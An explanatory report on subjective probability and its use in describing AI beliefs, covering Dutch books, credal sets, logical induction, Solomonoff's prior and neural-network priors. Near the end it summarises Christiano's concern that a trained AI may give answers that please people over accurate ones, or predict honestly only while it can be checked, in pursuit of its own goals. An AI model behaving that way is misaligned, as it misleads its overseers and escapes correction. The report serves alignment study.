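# Subjective probability in AI: representing what a system believes and relating it to human judgement

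## What is a subjective probability, and why describe an AI's beliefs with one?

A subjective probability, which philosophers also call a credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly an agent believes a claim. A value of 0 means the agent is certain that the claim is false, and 1 means it is certain that the claim is true. The agent is usually a person, but it could be anything that treats some claims as more likely than others, including a machine.

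The mathematics of probability began in 17th-century France, when Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal exchanged letters about games of chance. Andrey Kolmogorov gave it its standard axioms in 1933. People have disagreed from the start about what probabilities mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes the logician Augustus De Morgan, who held in 1847 that by degree of probability "we really mean, or ought to mean, degree of belief". In the 20th century, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed this idea into a theory of belief and choice. People can use the theory to write down what an AI system believes in a form they can check.

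### Frequencies and beliefs

Many people first learn about probability as a frequency. On this view, a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads because about half of its tosses land heads. This works for actuaries and gamblers, who deal with large numbers of similar cases. It is harder to apply to the 2020 US presidential election, which happened only once. If a probability is just the share of actual cases in which something happened, then Joe Biden's probability of winning that election was 1 out of 1, and a forecaster who put it at 70% the week before was wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case.

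Someone who defines probability as frequency can place the election in a larger class, such as all elections in which a sitting president ran. But the election belongs to many classes, and the frequency differs between them. Another option is to imagine the election repeated forever. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through infinite sequences of trials, accepted that on his definition the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person.

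If the 70% is a degree of belief, it can apply to an election that happens only once, because it describes the forecaster's information. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against a wrist. The coin already shows heads or tails, so the 50% is a fact about the person, not the coin. A friend who glimpsed the coin might reasonably say 60%.

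De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held an extreme form of this view. He wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in his 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reprints with notes. He meant that probability exists only in the beliefs of people who are unsure of something. They can be unsure about the future, the past, or even arithmetic. A person guessing the 2,001st digit of pi is in the same position as one guessing a random digit, although the digit of pi could not have been different.

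### The axioms and Bayes' rule

Write P(A) for an agent's credence in the claim A. The axioms are short:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is bound to be true.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The axioms of probability require, for example, that the credence in rain and the credence in no rain add up to 1. Credences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent.

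A conditional probability, P(A | B), is the probability of A given B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

For a fair die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. Applying the definition twice, once in each direction, yields Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a walker's credence in rain today is 0.3, and she then sees dark clouds. She believes that dark clouds come before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Her credence in seeing such clouds was therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and her credence in both clouds and rain was 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Her new credence in rain is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The 0.3 is called her prior and the 0.63 her posterior.

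Bayes' rule is a theorem, and nobody disputes it. Conditionalization is the further principle that an agent who learns E should adopt P(H | E) as its new credence in H. Neither determines the starting credence of 0.3, and the axioms leave starting credences open except for certainties.

### The Dutch book

The best-known argument that people's beliefs should obey the probability axioms is about betting. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, mentioned it in passing in 1926, and de Finetti worked it out independently. De Finetti took a person's credence in a claim to be the price at which that person would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

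Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6 and whose credence in no rain is also 0.6 would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.20, exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from this person for 80 cents and collect the dollar.

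A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the axioms guarantees a loss.

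The betting argument reveals a conflict in how a person with incoherent credences values things. As Ramsey commented, such a person would choose differently depending on how someone else packaged the same options. This conflict exists even if no bookmaker ever turns up. The threat of losing money is not enough to support the argument, because the person can refuse to bet, or can meet a bookmaker who takes the losing side of every bet, which guarantees the person a profit. Bets that are acceptable singly may also be unacceptable together. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but sensibly refuse to risk the whole $4.

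The second axiom is awkward too if it covers mathematical truths. Fermat's Last Theorem has been proven, so a credence of 0.9 in it would be incoherent, yet 0.9 seems sensible for somebody who has not heard of the proof. A fully coherent agent would have to see every logical consequence of everything at once, which no person or computer can do. It is better to treat coherence as an ideal that real agents approach to some degree.

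In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended the axioms without appealing to bets. He measured how far credences lie from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. With squared distance, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 either way, so this coherent pair is always closer to the truth. Joyce proved that, under a wide range of distance measures, for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every case.

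### From beliefs to choices

Dollars are a bad measure of what people care about, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire. Decision theorists therefore use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's own values. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

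The walker who saw the clouds has to decide whether to take her umbrella. She rates a dry walk with free hands 10, a soaking 0, and a walk with the umbrella 6 in any weather.

| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility, credence in rain 0.30 | Expected utility, credence in rain 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

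Before she looked at the sky, she would have left the umbrella at home. Now she takes it, though only her belief has changed, not her values. A neighbour shares her credence of 0.63 but owns a good raincoat, and so values walking in the rain without an umbrella at 5 instead of 0. Leaving the umbrella behind has an expected value of about 6.8 for the neighbour, who therefore leaves it at home.

Ramsey saw that one can run this calculation backwards. If the walker is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it, her credence in rain must be 0.4, because the two options have equal expected utility only at that value. This inference depends on her utilities, which Ramsey also derived from her preferences. He started with a proposition she does not care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers one prize to another, but is indifferent between getting the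 better prize on heads and the worse on tails, and the reverse. Her credence in heads is then one half. Ramsey could use that credence to construct a scale of her utilities, and then use the utilities to work out her other credences.

Savage, an American statistician, made this into a complete theory in 1954. He listed conditions on an agent's preferences among acts, such as that an agent who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. He then proved that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit, though this uniqueness rests on an assumption about values that a later section examines. According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Savage made it compelling that people should behave as though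 their beliefs were personal probabilities. Ramsey supplied the method of measuring belief through choice, de Finetti the account of coherence, and Savage the theorem that economists and statisticians adopted.

### Coherent, calibrated and informative

A coherent agent can still be wrong, just as a witness's story can be consistent but entirely false. The essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* imagines someone born with a credence of 0.9 in winning a lottery that sells a hundred million tickets. If their credence in losing is 0.1 and the rest of their beliefs fit, they are coherent. Reflection won't help them, because by their own reckoning any other number would be a mistake.

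Calibration compares an agent's credences with the facts. An agent is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. Frequencies can therefore be used to test beliefs, even though they fail to explain what single-case probabilities mean. The test needs many claims, so a single forecast of one election cannot be well or badly calibrated.

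Calibration is not enough either. Suppose it rains in a town on 70% of days, and a forecaster there announces a 70% chance of rain every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are nearly useless because they are the same every day. A colleague who studies the sky says 90% on five days out of seven and 20% on the other two, and it rains on 90% and 20% of those days respectively. He is calibrated too, but his forecasts are more useful. A resident with the walker's utilities, who should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 40%, would carry it every day under the constant forecast, for an average utility of 6. With the colleague's forecasts, the same resident can leave it at home two days a week and averages about 6.6. The two forecasters differ in informativeness, which is how far their credences separate the cases in which a claim is true from those in which it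 is false.

An agent can even be informative but badly calibrated. Suppose a third forecaster says 90% on every day that turns out wet and 10% on every day that turns out dry. It rains on all of the 90% days and none of the 10% days, so the 90% is too low and the 10% is too high. Yet anyone would rather have these forecasts than a constant 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* reports that some authors think calibration is a poor measure of credences because the better calibrated of two agents can have credences further from the truth on every claim. Proper scoring rules, which this report discusses with the training of models, reward both calibration and informativeness.

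### Why use credences for a machine?

The umbrella example shows why we describe an AI's beliefs with a subjective probability. An agent's choice depends on both what it believes and what it wants, so an observer who sees only a bad choice may not know which of the two led to it.

Suppose a program that advises a hospital on whether to admit patients with chest pain recommends sending a man home, and he turns out to be having a heart attack. If the doctors consider a missed heart attack 50 times as bad as a needless admission, the program should recommend admission whenever the chance of a heart attack is above about 2%. The program may have had a credence of 1% when the evidence supported 10%. Or it may have had a credence of 10%, but its designers had treated a missed heart attack as only 5 times as bad as a needless admission, which raises the threshold to about 17%. Both errors lead to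 the same advice but need different fixes. A wrong credence calls for better data or better inference, while a wrong weight calls for talking with doctors and patients about what matters to them, because medical records can't settle that question.

If the designers build the program with separate credences and utilities, they can specify and check each one. They can compare the credences with what later happened to patients, and show the utilities to the people whose interests are at stake. They can also change one without changing the other, updating the credences when a new study appears and the utilities when the hospital changes its priorities. They can't specify, check or change the two separately in a program that only maps symptoms to advice.

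Describing a machine as having credences need not imply that it has an inner life. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, an agent's credences are those in the pair of probability function and utility function that makes the best sense of how it is disposed to behave. A program can have dispositions to behave, so it can have credences in this sense. Critics such as Lyle Zynda object that preferences that fit a probability function also fit other, non-probabilistic descriptions, and ask why the probabilistic one should count as the agent's real beliefs. This objection is less pressing for an engineer than for a philosopher, because an engineer can prefer the probabilistic description on the grounds that it is the one people know how to test. Even so, describing a system by a set of credences is not the same as finding those credences inside it.

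Beliefs are also harder to separate from values than they appear in the hospital example. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. The money would have been worthless if he had won, so we can't infer from the price he paid how likely he thought the end of the world was. Ramsey knew that choices depend on both beliefs and values, and wrote that the difficulty "is like that of separating two different co-operating forces". Later sections examine how far we can separate them in an AI, whether by watching its choices or by designing it so that people supply the values.

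## Is one number enough to represent uncertainty?

So far, every agent has held one number for each claim. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives two cases that show why this can seem too simple. In the first, someone has tossed a biased coin thousands of times and 83% of the tosses landed heads, so her credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 83%. In the second, a stranger on the street pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. An onlooker could set her credence that the next object will be toothpaste at 54%, 91% or 18%, but the evidence favours none of these numbers.

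The onlooker could settle on 0.5. But that is also her credence that a fair coin will land heads, and she knows far more about the coin than about the bag. A single number represents the balance of her evidence but not how much she has.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which people seem to act on that difference. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. They then choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow", again for $100.

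Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Both times they pick the bet whose chances they know. If they are maximizing expected utility, no single set of credences fits both choices. If r, b and y are their credences in the three colours, the first choice requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. How much they value money makes no difference, because every bet pays the same $100.

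A defender of single credences can reply that these people are making a mistake. A yellow ball wins both bets in the second pair, so it gives no reason to switch from red to black. Another reply is that people are suspicious of the bets, since in ordinary life a person who offers a bet often knows something the other party doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports an argument by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people who suspect this in the experiment could make Ellsberg's choices with precise credences. Some experiments also find the pattern less common than economists once thought. The urn shows that one number per claim can't describe an agent who cares whether the chances are known, but it doesn't prove that a rational agent needs more than one number.

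### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set represents such an agent's beliefs with many probability functions, each a complete set of coherent credences. For the urn, every function gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black varies from 0 to 2/3 across the functions, with yellow making up the rest. The lower and upper probabilities of a claim are the lowest and highest that any function in the set gives it. When new evidence comes in, the agent updates each function by conditionalization.

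Since the members may disagree about which option is best, the agent also needs a rule for choosing. One such rule goes by the worst case. The agent works out the expected utility of each option according to every member, notes the lowest figure, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the urn looks like this:

| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
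|---|---|---|
| Red | 33 | 33 |
| Black | 0 | 67 |
| Red or yellow | 33 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 67 | 67 |

The worst-case rule picks red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most of Ellsberg's choosers do.

Credal sets can make learning difficult, however. Suppose an agent's credences in a hypothesis range from 0.1 to 0.8, and it sees evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, the range moves up to about 0.31 to 0.94. But a range of 0 to 1 would stay the same, because credences of exactly 0 and 1 never change and the set always contains others so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence hardly changes them. Peter Walley, a statistician who did much to develop the theory, accepted this result. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state to start from, and that an agent could still learn if it started with a set nearly as wide.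 Anyone building a machine with a credal set must therefore still decide which starting credences to leave out.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga's objection is about action. He imagines offering an agent two bets, one after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather between the two offers. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish.

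An agent with a single credence in rain never refuses both bet A and bet B. Bet A is worth taking if the credence is below 0.6, and bet B if it is above 0.4, so every credence meets at least one of these conditions. If the agent instead has a credal set that runs from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth taking on some credences in the set but not on others, and the same is true of bet B. A permissive rule, which allows any option that is best on at least one credence in the set, lets the agent turn down A and then turn down B.

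Elga considers several stricter rules and rejects them all. The agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint of the range, 0.45, but then it would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and the range would serve no purpose. After each choice, it could drop from its range the probabilities that count against that choice, but then putting on a rain poncho would make someone more confident of rain. Or it could plan to accept B after refusing A, but Elga replies that an agent who cares only about money has no reason to stick to the plan, since bet B pays the same whether or not someone offered bet A first. He concludes that perfectly rational agents have sharp credences, meaning a single number for each claim.

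The best reply is that the worst-case rule passes Elga's test if the agent thinks ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the numbers before arguing against the reply. If the agent has accepted bet A, accepting bet B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a worst case of −$5, so the agent accepts. If the agent has refused A, accepting B has a worst case of −$7.50, while refusing it leaves $0, so the agent refuses. The agent can foresee this when it considers A, so it is choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and it takes both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that an agent who follows this rule never refuses both bets, whatever its credal set, provided it knows that it will keep its beliefs and choose rationally the second time. He also proves that several more permissive rules fail even under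 these conditions. Elga, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not rule out the worst-case rule.

Mahtani objects that people without precise credences can't predict their own bets. If they are asked to pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains on some distant day, they waver and then decide on a whim. So when they are deciding on bet A, they can't work out what they will do at bet B. This is a serious problem for the worst-case rule as an account of people, but it is less serious for a machine, because an engineer can program the rule in and let the machine use it to predict its own next choice.

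Elga points out that the worst-case rule can also require an agent to pay to avoid information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White helps show how. A friend picks a claim about which the agent knows nothing. He writes the claim on the heads side of a fair coin if it is true, or its denial if it is false, and writes the other one on the tails side. He then paints over the heads and tails markings and flips the coin. Before the agent looks, her credence in heads is exactly 0.5. If she sees the claim facing up, the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so her credence in heads spreads to cover everything from 0 to 1. The same happens if she sees the denial.

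Suppose she can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 on heads. Without looking, she would buy it and expect to gain 10 cents. After looking, her worst case is a worthless ticket, so she would refuse. She can foresee this, so under the rule she would pay up to 10 cents not to look. An agent with a single credence would never pay to avoid free information, because free information can't lower the expected utility of its choices.

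Unlike Chandler, *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Even without that argument, the two bets count against permissive rules, not against credal sets as such. An agent with a credal set can avoid Elga's trap if it is sometimes willing to pay to remain ignorant.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

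Credal sets don't help an agent that has all the evidence it needs but hasn't worked out what follows from it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit might sensibly give the claim a credence of 0.1, but the probability axioms allow only a credence of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Every member of a credal set obeys those axioms, so they would all have to give the claim the same credence.

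Uncertainty of this kind, about what follows from things one already knows, is called logical uncertainty. The Dutch book test is too strict for it, because a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the agent doesn't can guarantee a profit (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

Logical induction replaces this test with one that a computer can pass. Each day, the agent buys and sells shares in mathematical statements, using its credences as prices. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover slowly proves more statements over time. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent passes if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. A polynomial-time trader is, roughly, one whose daily computing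 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

Suppose the agent kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for one digit of pi after another. A trader could sell a share in each claim, pay out a dollar on about one in ten, and make an average of about 10 cents a share forever. To pass the test, the agent must learn to charge about 10 cents, even for digits it has had no time to compute, as long as there is no quick way to predict them. If a price swung up and down forever, a trader could also keep buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices of any agent that passes must eventually settle on coherent credences. They also gave an algorithm that passes.

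The algorithm needs far too much computation to be useful. It has to prevent every polynomial-time trader from exploiting it, and its inventors say that it uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions to work on. Its good properties hold only in the long run, with weak guarantees about how long that takes, so its credence in a particular digit on a particular day could be badly wrong. The algorithm proves that a computer program can have sensible credences about unproven mathematics, but its inventors call it "ultimately impractical", and it isn't a design for a working AI.

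### Experts and AI catastrophe

Experts who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), are in much the same position as the onlooker with the stranger's bag. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that some of this disagreement may come from the question itself.

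Lohn gives the example of a die when someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At least two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides.

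Lohn splits an expert's view of AI risk into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. He calculates a probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two. An expert with values of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 therefore has a probability of 0.25, as does one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, even though the first thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring and the second thinks there is almost no evidence. Lohn recommends that policymakers go on asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

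These questions take little effort to ask, and the answers would show whether two experts disagree about the evidence or about how much of it is missing. But Lohn's figures for the two groups are only illustrations, because nobody asked the experts to split their views this way. There is also more than one way to combine experts' views. Suppose one expert assigns 15% of their belief to catastrophe and another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of 0.042, and another gives 0.32 because it counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. He also says that the new numbers may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice estimating.

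Elga's question about how to act also applies to Belief and Plausibility. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997 for the expert with almost no evidence. A policymaker who applied the worst-case rule would treat catastrophe as nearly certain because so little is known. Belief and Plausibility describe the expert's uncertainty better than 0.25 does, but the policymaker still has to decide how much weight to give ignorance.

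### A committee of language models

A language model normally gives a single set of probabilities for the next word. One word may get nearly all the probability either because the evidence supports it or because training happened to settle on it. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, try to tell these cases apart with a credal set. They train five adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each is trained with different settings on a different random sample of the same data. The lowest and highest probabilities the five adapted models give an answer become its lower and upper probabilities.

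The model gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that have not been ruled out. This is the most permissive of the rules that Chandler compares. Its permissiveness does less harm here than in Elga's bets, because a model can show a user several answers, while a bettor has to accept or refuse each bet.

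Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. On questions about a passage of text, they committed 31–48% of the time. When the researchers swapped in the wrong passage, this rate fell, as it should, to 4–8%.

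Much of the benefit came from the adapters. With Google's Gemma model, when each method answered the 80% of passage questions it was most confident about, the credal method got 85.0% right, compared with 84.5% for averaging the same five adapters and 79.5% for the original model. The credal method beat averaging by about 8 points in its best cases and did worse in a few others. Its clearer advantage is that it determines when to abstain without a tuned confidence threshold.

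Agreement among the adapters doesn't show that an answer is well founded. The Gemma adapters committed on 97% of harmful requests, compared with 38% of harmless ones, because safety training had taught all five to refuse. The five also share one underlying model, so if it has learned something false, they may all repeat it with a high lower probability. This credal set covers only five ways of fine-tuning one model, a much narrower range than the evidence allows.

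## Where should an AI's starting beliefs come from?

The walker who saw dark clouds started with a credence of 0.3 in rain, which did not come from the axioms or Bayes' rule. An AI also needs starting credences about everything it might have to predict. These can still matter however much data the AI has, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* with an example small enough to check by hand.

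### Two rules that fit the same data

A rule takes any whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner sees that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does the rule return for 0?

The obvious guess is that the rule returns its input, so the answer is 0. Another rule fits the three observations equally well. It computes x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and keeps the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this rule also returns those inputs unchanged, but it turns 0 into 9.

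Suppose one learner starts with a credence of 0.9 in the obvious rule and 0.1 in the cubic one, and another starts with the reverse. Both rules assign probability 1 to the observations, so Bayes' rule leaves both learners' credences unchanged. One is 90% sure that the answer is 0, and the other is 90% sure that it is 9. Seeing the answer would settle this disagreement, but other rules fit all four observations and give different results for 1.

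A learner could try to avoid favouring any rule by giving every possible rule the same prior. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. The learner's credence in each answer is therefore 1/19, the same as before it saw any data.

Past experience can't supply the starting beliefs either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the same result for a learner that uses earlier problems to work out which rules to expect in the next one. They also imagine creatures evolving, where each follows one fixed rule and survives the day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If the first generation contains every rule equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) similarly argue that some constraints on the hypotheses a child considers must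 be innate, though children can learn others, such as the expectation that things with the same name have the same shape.

### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to suit any problem. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains its construction and criticises it. Each hypothesis is a computer program that makes predictions, and a program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight.

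Suppose that in some programming language the obvious rule takes 20 bits and the cubic rule takes 35. Their weights are about one in a million and one in 34 billion, a ratio of 2¹⁵, or 32,768 to 1. Both rules fit the three observations, so the ratio stays the same, and a learner choosing between just these two would be 99.997% sure that the answer for 0 is 0. If the answer turned out to be 9, that would eliminate the obvious rule, and the learner would shift all its probability to the cubic rule despite its low starting weight.

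The low weight can add only a limited amount to the learner's total error. We can measure the error of each prediction as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a prediction of 50% has an error of one bit. However long the data run, a learner with the universal prior accumulates at most 35 bits more error than someone who used the 35-bit program from the start, the same amount as from predicting 35 coin tosses at 50% each.

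No computer can run this learner. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence in which every bit is one the program gave a probability of 50% or less. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program never learns to predict it. So no computer program can learn to predict every sequence a computer can generate.

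The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for the cubic rule, that rule might take 5 bits and the obvious one 20, and the odds would instead favour the cubic rule by 32,768 to 1. A fixed-length translator can turn programs in one language into programs in another, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Sterkenburg points out, though, that for any particular set of data, two languages can differ by any amount. He also doubts that simplicity explains why the universal prior works. The prior is guaranteed to learn because it gives every hypothesis some weight, and many other priors do the same.

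Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring a description's length relative to the information a learner already has. Someone without a copy of *Hamlet* needs the whole text to describe it, while someone who knows where to find one needs only a few words. They prove that another algorithm can predict better than this version of the universal prior only to the extent that the algorithm's code already contains information about the data. This gives a reason to prefer one language over another, but it makes the prior depend on what the AI's designers have given it. The prior also still can't run on a computer, so any practical system that favours short explanations, including the proposed Scientist AI discussed in a later section, has to approximate.

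### The prior in a neural network

Engineers who train a neural network usually don't write down a prior. They adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it fits the data. But a large network can fit the same data in an enormous number of ways, so something other than the data must determine which one training finds.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) treats an untrained network as having a prior over functions. A function's prior probability is the chance that the network computes it when its weights are set at random.

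Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. About 18 quintillion functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other half. The networks did much better when the true function was simple, because random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. When the researchers started from larger random weights, which weakens the bias toward simple functions, the networks still fit the training half perfectly but did worse on the other half when the true function was simple. Every network did badly when the true function was very complex.

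Training also found roughly the same functions that Bayes' rule would select from this prior. A network can learn approximately as if it contained a list of weighted hypotheses, even if it contains no such list.

This implicit prior resembles the universal prior in some ways. Training often includes weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. For networks that apply the same layers in a loop, Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that the smallest total size of weights needed to compute a complex function is proportional to K / log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. With the right amount of weight decay, the best possible looped network would compress its data about as well as the single best hypothesis under the universal prior. Real training may not find that network, though, and Musat's partial results suggest that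 random weights don't reproduce the universal prior as a whole. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of this kind and finds that they lack a proof that a simple network will predict well.

A simple solution is sometimes a bad sign. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem that took nature millions of years to solve is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a very small network that seems to solve it has probably found a superficial feature that happens to work on the available data. The paper therefore uses small networks to detect such shortcuts. This method depends on a human judgement, absent from the training data, about how hard the problem is.

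### Why a mismatch could be dangerous

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was then at OpenAI, argues that the gap between a network's prior and human judgement is a safety problem. He calls the network's prior "somewhat strange" because it depends on details of how engineers optimise the weights. He thinks it is very different from what a person would believe after studying the same data.

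*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later essay, reconstructs Christiano's argument. People can train an AI directly only on answers they can check. Suppose they then ask it something they can't check, such as what a policy will do over the next fifty years. The AI could have learned to give the most accurate answer or the answer that looks best to the people asking. If the two agree on every training question, the data can't distinguish them, just as the three observations couldn't distinguish the obvious rule from the cubic. The prior then determines which one the AI learns, and Christiano suspects it favours pleasing answers, because what people will accept may be simpler to model than the truth.

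He has a similar worry about an AI that predicts well only because doing so serves a goal of its own. It would do as well in training as an honest predictor, but might stop predicting honestly once nobody could check its answers or change it. Even if that never happened, AIs that used hard-to-check knowledge to gain influence for themselves could outcompete AIs trained only on goals that people could check.

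Christiano is right that good performance in training doesn't rule out these outcomes. Whether they are likely depends on which behaviour is simpler for a large network, and experiments with seven yes-or-no inputs can't show that.

### Learning the prior

Christiano proposes that people supply the prior. Suppose D is a set of past forecasting questions with known answers, and D* is a set of new questions about the coming years. If both sets were small, a person could learn from D and then answer D*. If D were small but D* were large, people could answer a random sample of D*, and a network trained to imitate them could answer the rest.

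The hard case is when D contains billions of examples, which is too many for anyone to study. Christiano adds a text, Z, that holds the lessons of D in a form people can use. It might include some methods for extrapolating trends, background assumptions, and estimates such as "R0 is uniform between 2 and 3", where R0 is the number of people each infected person infects. The procedure has four steps:

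1. People judge how plausible different versions of Z are. They also answer questions on the assumption that a given Z is true, and a model f learns to predict these answers.
2. A computer searches for the Z that scores highest on plausibility plus fit to D.
3. People read the winning text, Z*, and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
4. A network learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest of D*.

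The score in the second step is

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log f(y | x, Z) over every question x in D with its answer y.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule, where people supply both the prior and the judgement of what each hypothesis predicts. Nobody has to consider all of D, because each answer concerns only one question.

A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether this only moves the problem to the last step, since the network used there has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that networks are reliable when their training examples are a random sample of the questions they will face. People extrapolate from the past to the future, and the network only fills in the gaps between their answers.

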